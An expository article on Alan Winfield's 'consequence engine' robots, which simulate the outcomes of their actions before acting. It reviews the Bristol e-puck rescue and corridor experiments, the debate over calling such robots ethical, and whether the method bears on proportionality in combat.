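# Consequence engines: robots that simulate the outcomes of their actions before acting, and whether the method could serve in combat

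## What a consequence engine is

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot that predicts how each action the robot could take next would affect the robot and the people near it. The robot runs the simulator before acting and uses the predictions to choose what to do. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, proposed the design, and his group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had it running on small wheeled robots by 2014.

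Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, explains the consequence engine with an imagined case. A robot and a person are crossing the same floor, and the person is heading for a deep hole. The robot has four candidate actions: bear left, go straight on, bear right or stand still. Before acting, it simulates all four and scores each outcome for itself and for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision.

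| Candidate action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Bear right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

If the robot goes left or stands still, it stays safe but the person falls. It can block the person's path only by bearing right, which causes a minor collision. Winfield's rule puts the person's safety first. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Bearing right has the lowest of the person's four danger scores (10, 10, 4 and 10), so the robot chooses it. An ordinary safety rule against touching people would have forbidden the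 only action that helps. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) likewise argues that the collision is against the rules but is still the more ethical choice because it prevents the greater harm.

### The loop

Winfield picked those scores by hand. A working engine has to produce them itself, in a loop that runs at least several times a minute.

The loop starts with a module that Winfield calls the object tracker-localiser, which supplies the position of everything nearby, the speed and direction of whatever is moving, and the robot's own position. This is difficult, but the laboratory work made it easier. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tracked reflective markers on top of each robot with an overhead motion-capture system and did not use the robots' onboard cameras.

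The tracking data then set the starting state of the internal model, which simulates the robot's body, sensors and motors, along with the walls, hazards, moving objects and other agents around it. The model also contains a copy of the robot's control program, so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would. The engine simulates the first candidate action for a fixed time, called the simulation horizon, and records the result. It then resets the model to the same starting state and simulates the next action. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) gives typical figures of 30 candidate actions, each simulated 10 seconds ahead.

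The engine that Blum and colleagues describe repeats its loop about twice a second, and its simulator runs at about 600 times real time. Half a second of computing therefore yields a simulation budget of 300 seconds, enough for 30 runs of 10 seconds each. A designer who wants the robot to consider more actions has to shorten each run or use a faster computer.

The engine also needs a model of other agents, and *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes two. The simpler one assumes that a person will keep the same speed and direction unless something blocks the way, so it fails when someone suddenly turns round. The more elaborate one treats the other agent as a copy of the robot and runs the whole engine from that agent's position, so it fails for anyone who does not choose the way the robot does, which presumably includes most people. The safety and rescue experiments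 used the simpler model, with robots called proxy humans playing the part of people.

After the simulation runs, an evaluation function ranks the actions by their predicted outcomes. The function can simply label each outcome "collision" or "no collision", but numerical scores allow the robot to pick the least bad action when every action is bad. Blum and colleagues scored each action by its progress towards the robot's goal and subtracted a large penalty if the simulation predicted danger.

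The robot's ordinary controller makes the final choice. In Winfield's original design, the controller receives only the actions that the engine has classed as safe and picks among them according to its task. Blum and colleagues send it every action with a score. The engine then discards its old predictions and repeats the loop with fresh tracking data. This helps because predictions about a collision improve as it gets nearer.

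Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) explains that the engine only rules out actions and never chooses one. Winfield argues from this that the engine cannot make the robot less safe. If it wrongly rules out a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly allows an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done without the engine.

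The argument holds when the engine makes only one of the two mistakes, but an engine that makes both at once can rule out the safe action that the controller preferred and leave it with an unsafe one. The argument also fails if the engine can send the robot into somebody's path, as in the example of the hole, because a false prediction that a person is about to fall could then cause a collision that a simpler robot would have avoided. By 2018 Winfield acknowledged that an engine might recommend new actions as well as rule out existing ones.

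### How it differs from other ways of controlling a robot

Most obstacle avoidance is reactive, meaning that the controller chooses each movement from the current sensor readings. If something is close on the left, for example, the robot turns right. Blum and colleagues list the usual safety measures for robots among people, such as low speed, warning lights and proximity sensors that halt the machine, and observe that these rely heavily on the human's intelligence. A reactive robot in Winfield's example might well stop before reaching the hole or the person. But its current sensor readings contain nothing that represents the fall, which is still some seconds away.

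Control engineers also use the term "internal model", but they usually mean a mathematical model of the "plant", the system under control. A set of linear differential equations describes how a motor or an arm responds to commands, and the outside world appears only as a disturbance that the controller must compensate for. A consequence engine simulates the robot's surroundings as well as the robot, including any agents that will respond to what the robot does.

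A static rule is a condition fixed in advance that permits, requires or forbids an action when given facts hold, for example "do not move if a person is within one metre". Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, gives the standard objection that the designer has to decide beforehand which rules to include, so the robot will cope badly with situations the designer did not foresee. A consequence engine also needs rules, because Winfield says that judging outcomes requires them, but it applies them to predicted results instead of present facts. Its designer need not have thought of every way a person can come to harm, as long as the simulator can reproduce them. The designer must still have decided what counts as harm, and how much each kind counts.

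The shift matters most for harm that the robot would cause by doing nothing. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that simulation lets a robot detect indirect consequences, such as the harm that follows if it fails to intercept a person walking into danger. A programmer could also write a rule for this ("intercept anyone approaching a hole"), but only for hazards they had thought of in advance.

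This comes from a difference in context representation, the form in which a machine stores the facts that bear on its choice. The one-metre rule reduces the situation to a yes or a no. A consequence engine represents where each thing is, how it is moving, and where it would be a few seconds later under each candidate action. This is much more information, but all of it concerns position and motion. In Winfield's example, the engine represents the simulated person's position and speed, but not their reason for walking that way.

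### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than the robots. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling, in which a person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about events. His examples of machines that already did this included Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which used pulleys and levers to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea, and the anti-aircraft predictor, which made calculations for aiming guns at moving aircraft. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and respond to emergencies before they arose.

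John Holland, the computer scientist best known for inventing genetic algorithms, made internal models central to his general theory of adaptation. In a survey of that work, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain that Holland counted tacit models as well as explicit ones. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient relies on a model that evolution built into it, while an animal that learns can build one from experience. In 1992 Holland wrote that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". Winfield took the idea of a consequence engine from that sentence.

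In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they test possible behaviours. Darwinian creatures cannot adapt as individuals, and only natural selection tests their behaviours. Skinnerian creatures learn by trying actions in the real world, which works as long as no trial kills them. Popperian creatures try actions in an internal model first and discard the bad ones. Winfield classes a robot with a consequence engine as an artificial Popperian creature.

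Both Bristol papers of 2018 also cite the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow, whose simulation theory of cognition holds that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) bases the theory on three assumptions. The brain can begin an action and suppress it before any muscle moves. It can activate its sensory areas without input from the senses. A suppressed action can also evoke the perception that the real action would probably have produced, which may then prompt another suppressed action, and so on. The robots resemble this theory less closely than the citations suggest. Hesslow deliberately avoids the concept of an internal model and insists that the brain simulates with the same machinery it uses to move and perceive. A consequence engine is a separate module, although the simulated robot inside it runs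 the real robot's control code.

Robots that simulate themselves also came before the Bristol work. Winfield cites a four-legged, starfish-like machine that Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006. It used internal simulation to learn the shape of its own body, and when damaged, it learned its new shape and recovered. Its model covered only the robot. In the same year Vaughan and Zuluaga, in *Use Your Illusion*, reported a mobile robot that rehearsed its tasks in a simulation of itself before attempting them. They thought this most useful for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", since the robot could fail in simulation without harm. Winfield says this robot also simulated its surroundings, and he calls the work perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a self-model to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions. In the example of the hole, the robot also scores what happens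 to somebody else.

### Fidelity and the reality gap

Craik saw the main weakness of this method in 1943: a model is an analogy, and every analogy fails somewhere. But a model only has to work like the real thing in the aspects under consideration. Kelvin's machine, for example, used pulleys to predict tides without looking like a tide.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches reality in the respects that matter to the decision. The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what then happens. Roboticists first used the phrase for the mismatch between real sensors and motors and their idealized simulated versions, but a prediction can also go wrong because the simulation started from inaccurate tracking data. When Blum and colleagues measured the gap for their own simulator, they attributed most of the growth in error to a motion-capture system that was misaligned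 by about three degrees.

Higher fidelity is not always better, because a more detailed simulation takes longer to run. Winfield cites a detailed simulation of a humanoid, the ECCE-Robot, that ran on a workstation at about a quarter of real-time speed. At that rate, simulating ten seconds ahead takes forty seconds, which is too slow to stop the person from falling into the hole. Winfield suggested that a practical robot might need to vary its simulation's fidelity according to the danger it detects, and called this a substantial research problem.

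The horizon, or how far ahead the robot simulates, involves a similar trade-off. If it is too short, the simulation ends before the robot reaches the hazard, but if it is too long, errors accumulate and the computing budget runs out. Blum and colleagues also point out that almost every action leads to some danger when simulated far enough ahead, so a robot that avoided all predicted danger would be unable to act.

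### Why the question arises for weapons

There were no weapons in the Bristol experiments. Combat comes into the matter because the law of armed conflict judges an attack partly by what the attacker could expect it to do, and a weapon that chose its own targets would need some means of forming that expectation. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the three duties that matter most here:

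- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precaution in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

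A simulator is more relevant to proportionality and precaution than to distinction. Distinction depends mostly on what a person or object is at the moment of attack, and if the tracking module has labelled a farmer as a soldier, every simulated run will repeat the mistake. Proportionality and precaution depend much more on what is about to happen. Encoded constraints, the approach of Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, also look weakest on these two principles. Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known governor could make the inference needed to assess whether a response was proportional.

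Simulation might supply part of that inference, such as an estimate of how many people a blast would reach. A simulator cannot predict whether that number is excessive, so somebody has to write the answer into the evaluation function beforehand, as Winfield did when he scored a bump as 4 and a fall as 10.

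## The first test: small robots and a virtual hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, turned the example of the hole into an experiment. They tested whether a simple robot could predict, in real time, that somebody else was about to come to harm, and leave its own course to prevent it. They used e-pucks, wheeled research robots about the size of a hockey puck. One robot, called A after Isaac Asimov, had a consequence engine. The others, H and H2, were proxy humans.

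### The rule

A followed the rule from the example, so it considered its own safety only if every action was equally dangerous for the person. When the scores for the person are 10, 10, 4 and 10, the robot chooses the collision, and its own scores (0, 10, 4 and 0) do not affect the choice.

If the person is instead walking away from the hole, all four of their scores are 0, and the robot bears left or stands still. It does the same if the person will fall no matter what the robot does, because the four scores are again equal, at 10 each.

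Winfield and colleagues remark that this closely matches Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. But the rule puts any reduction in the person's danger, however small, ahead of the robot's own safety. If an action lowered the person's danger from 1 to 0 but scored 10 for the robot, the robot would take that action and destroy itself. Computed scores are also rarely exactly equal, so a working robot needs some way to ignore small differences.

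### The arena

The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A motion-capture system sent A every robot's position and heading, in place of an onboard sensor. A used its infra-red sensors only to avoid collisions at short range.

The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so the group ran it on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. They also moved the engine and the final choice of action to the laptop to reduce network delays. The laptop selected an action every half second, and the robot carried out that action in steps of a tenth of a second.

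H had no internal model and no information about the hole. It was programmed to drive straight ahead and steer away from anything its infra-red sensors detected. Each simulation covered ten seconds, in which H could travel about 70 cm and A up to a metre.

The engine had time to simulate about 30 candidate actions per decision, so the group laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and A's goal. Each candidate action was to drive to one of these points, some of which lay inside the hole. A grid over the whole arena would have taken too long to simulate.

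Nobody could write scores for all these actions by hand, so the group calculated them with potential functions. A potential function gives every point in a space a number, much as a map gives every point a height, and the robot heads for the points with the best values. One function favoured points that brought A closer to its goal. The other was zero until the simulation predicted imminent danger to another robot. It then favoured points that brought A closer to that robot, strongly enough to outweigh the goal. The basic value of each grid point p was the sum of the two:

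value(p) = goal(p) + rescue(p)

The engine then factored in the danger the simulation predicted for A and every other robot. Winfield and colleagues say that the rescue function was not strictly necessary, but that A reacted much faster with it.

The experiment left out the 4-point penalty that the table gives both parties for a collision. A lost no points for getting close to another robot, since the infra-red sensors already handled collisions. A therefore only had to get near enough for H to steer away, without having to weigh a small injury against a fatal one.

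### One proxy human

In the first trial A was alone. The group placed the start and the goal so that the goal function by itself would have driven A straight into the hole. The engine penalised every action that ended there, and A went round the hole in every run.

The second trial kept A's start and goal and added H, pointed directly at the hole. In a typical run, A began on the same course as before. After about 4 seconds the engine predicted that H would fall, and A turned to intercept it. At 5.6 seconds A cut across H's path, and H's avoidance program steered it away from the hole. A then returned to its original course and reached its goal after 14.8 seconds. A rescued H in every run, but Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

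This improved on a reactive robot, which would not leave its path for a robot that is not in its way. The engine also worked despite an inaccurate internal model. The model assumed that H would travel in a straight line, which H did not quite do, and the simulated robots did not move exactly like the real ones. With new tracking data every half second, these errors shrank as A approached H.

### Two proxy humans

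The group added a third trial because they wanted to report something more interesting than a robot that worked. In *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield recalls that they had already started writing the paper when they decided to add a second proxy, H2. Both proxies headed for the hole from the same distance, and A had to deal with both.

| Result | Runs (of 33) | Share |
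|---|---|---|
| A rescued both proxies | 3 | 9% |
| A rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| A rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

A therefore saved at least one proxy in 19 runs, or about 58%. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* reports that A itself stayed out of the hole in every trial. The paper also reconstructs the engine in a form that a computer can check.

The 14 failures are odd because A clearly had time to rescue one of the two proxies. In the videos, the group saw A start towards one proxy, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose too much time to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. In one such run, the engine had predicted danger to both proxies by 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds A was still caught between them, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to rescue either. It then turned round and carried on to its own goal.

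This happened because A had no memory of its decisions. Every half second the engine scored all the actions from scratch, without taking into account that A had already set off towards H. When two proxies were in equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the ranking. The same rescoring had made the rescue of a single proxy reliable, because it let A correct its prediction errors on the way.

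The successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and timing, which sometimes led the engine to predict danger to one proxy before the other. Because the engine ran only twice a second, even a slight difference could make it predict danger to one proxy half a second earlier, and A went to that one. Once that proxy was safe, the situation was the same as in the second trial, and in three runs A had enough time left to save the other proxy too.

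The 58% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the engine rescues people. It mostly reflects how unevenly the robots happened to start, and a laboratory that lined them up more precisely would probably have seen more failures. With 33 runs, the figure is also uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, arguing that such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to program the robot to prefer, say, a child to an adult, but a weaker reason to let it keep switching between H and H2. Picking one proxy at random and sticking with it would have required no judgment about whose life matters more, and would probably have saved at least one proxy in most of the runs that failed.

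Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, and called this "just as bad" in their slides on the experiment, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*. They may have been thinking of a robot that keeps heading for someone no longer in danger. Engineers often compromise by having the machine change course only if the new option is better by a clear margin. This would have kept most of the benefit of fresh predictions.

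### What the group supplied by hand

The engine predicted outcomes and chose actions, but the group did much of the work that a robot outside a laboratory would have to do for itself. They programmed the arena and the hole into the simulator beforehand and, in Winfield's account, just told A where the hole was. If someone had moved the hole during a run, A could not have responded. The motion-capture system supplied the other robots' positions and headings. In every experiment, A chose from the same set of candidate actions, laid out on a grid that the group had placed around the hole.

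They also wrote the proxies' behaviour, which made the prediction and the rescue much easier. A's model assumed that H would go straight ahead, as it was programmed to do. The rescue worked because H always steered away from an approaching robot. A person might stop, trip over the robot, or step round it and carry on towards the hole. The experiment is still a proof of principle, which is how Winfield and colleagues describe it. But when A got its perfect score with one proxy, it was faster than H and had an almost correct model of H's behaviour.

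### Whether this is ethics

Winfield and colleagues called A "minimally ethical", but said they were not claiming it was ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. The phrase still started an argument, which a 2020 survey avoids by listing the experiment and its follow-ups under "falling prevention" (*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020).

Winfield began *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) by answering "not very". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper, thought the word "ethical" was legitimate in a limited sense. Any plausible moral theory, she wrote, has to pay some attention to consequences. A robot that does so is responding to one kind of moral consideration, even if nobody can say that it chooses the right action overall. Winfield also started with consequences for a practical reason, because a simulator can estimate them.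 It is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or has virtues.

Both sides of the argument use a classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys as riders.
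- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
- Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about a variety of situations and decide what to do, including when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

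Winfield classes A as an explicit agent because it simulates the consequences of its actions, evaluates them and applies rules to choose between them. It falls well short of a full agent because it must follow its programmers' rules and cannot justify its actions. Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie". In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) puts A closer to the cash machine, as an implicit agent that handles one specific situation and offers no reasons.

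This disagreement is partly about definitions. Winfield summarises an explicit agent as a machine that can reason about ethics, which A arguably can do. Moor's own definition is more demanding, and A does not meet it, because A can recognise only one hazard and had no way to resolve the conflict when two proxies needed help at once. Moor concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

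In a later article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor recommends judging a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with those of humans, or by asking it to justify them. A compares well with humans when there is one proxy to save, but badly when there are two, since few people would defend letting both fall when there was time to save one. A cannot justify its decisions, although an engineer could reconstruct the reasons for them from the scores.

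Sharkey's main objection is that the experiment is about safety rather than morality. On this view, moral competence is for ambiguous situations, where there is no single correct answer and the right choice depends on understanding the people involved. Keeping a robot out of a hole only requires understanding the physical surroundings. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly criticise the whole field. They argue that equating morality with preventing harm is very reductive, since lift doors have sensors and lawn mowers have guards, yet nobody calls these machines moral. They also argue that the word "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them.

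The objection fits the trial with one proxy well, because that trial had one right answer and A found it. The trial with two comes closer to Sharkey's idea of a moral problem, since nothing in the physical layout determines whom to save. But the group had declined to program that choice, so it was left to chance.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots* that A lacks the ability to learn. They hold that a decision is ethical only if it is part of developing ethical expertise, and conclude that it was misleading to suggest the robot made ethical decisions. According to Sharkey, their criteria require a machine to sense some of the outside world, have a function that measures how acceptable the current situation is, and be able to reprogram itself to do better next time. A arguably meets the first two criteria, at least with help from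 the laboratory. But it keeps no record of past decisions, so it would dither on the hundredth run as it did on the first. A robot that could reprogram itself would create a different problem, because its behaviour could change after its designers had finished testing it.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects several replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, including one from Winfield. He gives the example of a child absorbed in her phone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. If you stop her, you keep her safe, but most people would also call it a good act, because you foresaw what would happen and acted out of care for her. Winfield says that the intention makes the act ethical, and that a robot, which has no intentions of its own, puts its designers' good intentions into practice.

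If the designers' intentions are enough to make a machine ethical, the lift door is ethical too, because its designers did not want it to crush anyone. Moor would call the door an implicit agent, and Sharkey classes A the same way, so this reply is a substantial concession to Sharkey.

Susan and Michael Anderson, who also build machines meant to behave ethically, give a better reason for separating ethics from safety. They imagine a robot looking after a young child who runs towards the street as a car approaches. The robot might be right to push the child over, even though this causes some harm. A guard or a proximity sensor cannot choose a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Under Winfield's table, a robot can, because it accepts an outcome scored 4 to avoid one scored 10. The experiment did not include this choice because the group had left the harm of a collision out of the scores.

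Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who contributed to the same paper, argues that a safe robot can still behave wrongly. He gives the example of a very ill patient, still of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. A care robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is safe, but many people would think it was doing something wrong. Robot A has the same weakness because its model doesn't include people's intentions. It would block someone climbing into a hole to repair a pipe just as readily as someone who hadn't seen the hole.

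Sharkey cares about the word "ethical" because owners who consider a robot ethical may more easily forget that they are responsible for what it does, and may use it in roles that require judgement it lacks. Sharkey would therefore rather keep robots out of such roles than try to make them moral, and gives weapons that select their own targets as the most prominent example.

Winfield's position is closer to this than the label "ethical robot" suggests. In the 2019 replies he describes such robots as laboratory prototypes for testing hypotheses and says he is sceptical about using them in the real world. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still considers explicit ethical agents largely a research programme, partly because nobody has turned ethical theory into rules that a machine can apply consistently and fast enough.

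## The corridor test: what prediction gained and what it cost

In the 2014 test, the robot had to look after someone else. Blum and colleagues later gave the engine a simpler task in a more crowded place, where the robot had to cross a corridor while keeping its distance from everyone around it. They also ran a reactive controller through the same situations, so their figures show how much the engine helped and how much it slowed the robot down.

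### The corridor

Six e-pucks shared a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One, the smart robot, started at the left end and had to reach a point 2 m away. Its top speed was 10 cm per second. The other five were proxy humans. They started at random positions, facing random directions, and each drove straight at its own fixed speed. When a proxy human's infra-red sensors detected a wall or another robot a few centimetres away, it steered clear and drove on.

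Blum and colleagues counted the smart robot as unsafe whenever another robot, but not a wall, was within 22 cm of it. They call the share of a run spent in this state the danger ratio. It measures closeness rather than collisions, which even the reactive robot avoided.

A safety distance of 22 cm is hard to keep in such a narrow corridor. A reactive robot's danger ratio rises steadily as the safety distance grows, because a larger circle around the robot is more likely to contain one of the others. A robot with a consequence engine stays out of danger as long as its circle fits through the gaps between the others, and a preliminary study put the limit for this corridor just above 20 cm. The size of the engine's advantage therefore depends on the distance chosen, since both controllers would have done well with a much smaller one and failed with a much larger one.

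The reactive controller drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infra-red sensors detected something. The engine chose among 18 points to drive to, in a 6 by 3 grid along the corridor. The group used every starting arrangement twice, once for each controller, and drew lots for which e-puck would be the smart one, in case some had better motors than others. They did this 54 times with real robots and 88 times purely in simulation.

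| Mean per run | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Simulations per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

### The gain and the price

With real robots, the engine cut the unsafe share of the time by 92%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because runs with the engine were longer. In seconds, the unsafe time fell from about 5 per crossing to about 0.6, a drop of 87%, which is far too large to be chance. The unsafe share with the engine still averaged 2.0%, although Winfield later wrote that the likelihood of a proxy coming too close "falls to zero". The standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points, so the robot probably made most crossings with little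 or no danger and occasionally did much worse.

With the consequence engine, the robot took 61% longer and drove 37% further. (Blum and colleagues give rounder figures of 50% and 30%, which are close to the averages of the real and simulated results.) Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass. A robot working as a hospital porter could tolerate these increases. But Blum and colleagues introduce the engine as a way for robots to move fast through crowds in an emergency, and in the corridor the robot was faster without it.

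The engine also had better information than the reactive robot. It received every robot's position and heading from the motion-capture system. The reactive robot had only infra-red sensors with a range of a few centimetres, so it could not detect when another robot came within 22 cm. Some of the 92% therefore comes from detecting robots further away, which does not require simulation. Testing a reactive controller that received the same tracking data and turned away from any robot within, say, 30 cm would have shown how much.

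A second useful comparison would have been a robot that assumed each proxy would continue straight on its current course. The engine also simulates proxies bouncing off the walls and one another, and Blum and colleagues chose a narrow, crowded corridor so that these interactions would matter. They probably did, but without this comparison nobody can tell how much.

In the earlier paper *An Experimental Study of Anticipation in Simple Robot Navigation*, Johansson and Balkenius had two robots swap places under random, reactive, planning and anticipating controllers. They found that anticipating the other robot's behaviour could be an advantage. Blum and colleagues cite the same paper to support the claim that a reactive robot can do better on simple tasks, and that much depends on the quality of the predictions.

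### The simulation budget

The engine and its simulator ran on an ordinary laptop, which could simulate 300 seconds per decision, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. The group chose ten seconds because an e-puck covers about a metre in that time, which they considered roughly enough to get out of another robot's way. They ignored the time needed to score the results and choose an action because it was negligible compared with the simulation time.

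A grid of 6 by 5 points, as in 2014, uses up this budget. The group therefore added an attention area around the robot. The engine skips any action whose destination lies outside the area and does not simulate robots outside it. This cut the number of grid points tested by about half. The area is smaller behind the robot than in front, like the field of attention of many prey animals. The group chose its size by trial and error in simulation.

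In the corridor, this left plenty of spare computing time. Nine simulations of 15 seconds, the longest the engine allowed, come to 135 seconds, less than half of the budget. The group could also have added more computers, since the simulations do not depend on one another. The attention area does reduce warning time, because the engine cannot predict anything about a robot it has left out. That was safe enough among e-pucks, none of which could overtake the smart robot at full speed, but it would be less safe around a person who could run up from behind.

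### How wrong the predictions were

To measure the reality gap, the group recorded the paths of six robots as they drove around the arena for 489 seconds. Meanwhile, the simulator predicted the robots' movements over various lengths of time, and the group later compared the predicted paths with the real ones. The median error, as a share of the distance driven, grew linearly with the length of the prediction.

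Blum and colleagues attributed this growth mainly to the three-degree misalignment of the motion-capture system. A three-degree rotation moves a point one metre from the centre by about 5 cm, so the simulated robots met the walls slightly too early or too late. The group expected the simulator's own errors to grow roughly with the square of time, so they would matter more in longer predictions. Rerunning the engine every half second limited both kinds of error.

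In the purely simulated runs, the engine made its predictions with the same program that then moved the robots, so the simulator could not be wrong about the physics. The results table gives an unsafe share of 0.35% for those runs and about six times that with real robots. The reactive robot, which predicted nothing, did about equally badly in both settings, and the difference between 22.3% and 25.2% could easily be chance. The real corridor was therefore not much more dangerous in itself, and most of the engine's extra 1.7 percentage points probably came from imperfect predictions.

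Blum and colleagues describe simulation and reality as remarkably close, but the simulated reactive robot was slower than the real one. It took 25.3 seconds instead of 19.6 to drive the same 1.93 m, an average of 7.6 cm per second instead of 9.8. The difference may have come from how the group ran the simulated experiments. If the engine's own predictions had the same lag, a ten-second simulation would have placed the robot about 22 cm behind its real position, which is the entire safety distance.

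The group also discarded the 10 to 20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck, usually against a wall, because its virtual infra-red sensors responded too weakly. Real robots did not get stuck, since noise in their movements shook them loose. Leaving these runs out was reasonable for a comparison between controllers, but they were also the runs in which the simulator was most obviously wrong.

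The engine accounted for none of this. It applied the same 22 cm whether a predicted encounter was one second away or ten, although the ten-second prediction was much less reliable. Newer planners can do better. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes a robot that compares its forecasts of pedestrians' movements with what the pedestrians then do. It keeps a separate running estimate of the error for each look-ahead time, so it can give people more room where its forecasts have been poor.

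### Why looking too far ahead paralyses the robot

A robot that simulates further ahead gets more warning, but it also finds more danger. Suppose that in a busy corridor a simulated path has a 5% chance of running into danger in each second. About 60% of paths are still clear after 10 seconds, 21% after 30 seconds, and 5% after a minute. A robot with 18 candidate actions would have about eleven safe ones if it simulated ten seconds ahead, about one if it simulated a minute ahead, and usually none if it simulated further.

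The group dealt with this by letting the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds, separately for each action. If the engine finds an action safe, it simulates that action 50% further ahead at the next decision. If it finds danger, it shortens the horizon by 20% and immediately reruns the simulation. For example, if an action leads to a close encounter in 10 seconds, an engine simulating 15 seconds ahead detects the danger and cuts the horizon to 12 seconds, then to 9.6, where the encounter no longer appears and the action counts as safe. An action can therefore stay ruled out only if the danger falls within the first 7.5 seconds.

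This keeps the robot moving by letting it ignore distant danger, which is sensible when it will look again in half a second. Blum and colleagues mention a smoother alternative, in which the engine would count every predicted danger but give less weight to those further off. They did not need it because their horizon was short.

Robots in real crowds have the same difficulty, which Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *TASC* (2026) still describes freezing as a danger in dense crowds for planners that do not model how people make room for a robot.

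A robot can also be too cautious without being boxed in. In 300 trials, the planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) had no collisions, but it ran out of time in 7% of trials in sparse crowds and 59% in dense ones. It chose paths that made little progress and waited for people to move out of the way. A comparison planner that ignored where people were heading succeeded in only 18% of the dense trials, mostly because it hit people.

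In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to choose its horizon according to how many of the people nearby seemed willing to make way. In simulated crowds of 20, it reached its goal in 88 to 96% of runs and ran out of time in fewer than 1%, while a more cautious robot ran out of time in 5 to 8%. But the robot with the flexible horizon spent 20 to 26% of its time inside people's safety distance, compared with only about 12% for the cautious one. Time inside the safety distance is nearly the same measure as the danger ratio. The flexible robot got through faster by passing closer to people, so choosing the horizon did not remove the trade-off found in the corridor.

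### The search tree

Part of the paralysis comes from the engine's simplifying assumption that the robot will stick to one action for the whole simulation. A real robot that saw trouble coming after six seconds would change course, but the simulated one drives on into it, so the engine overestimates how dangerous distant events are. The engine also cannot plan a sequence such as "wait three seconds, then go". It can only choose to wait, then check again every half second until it finds that going is safe.

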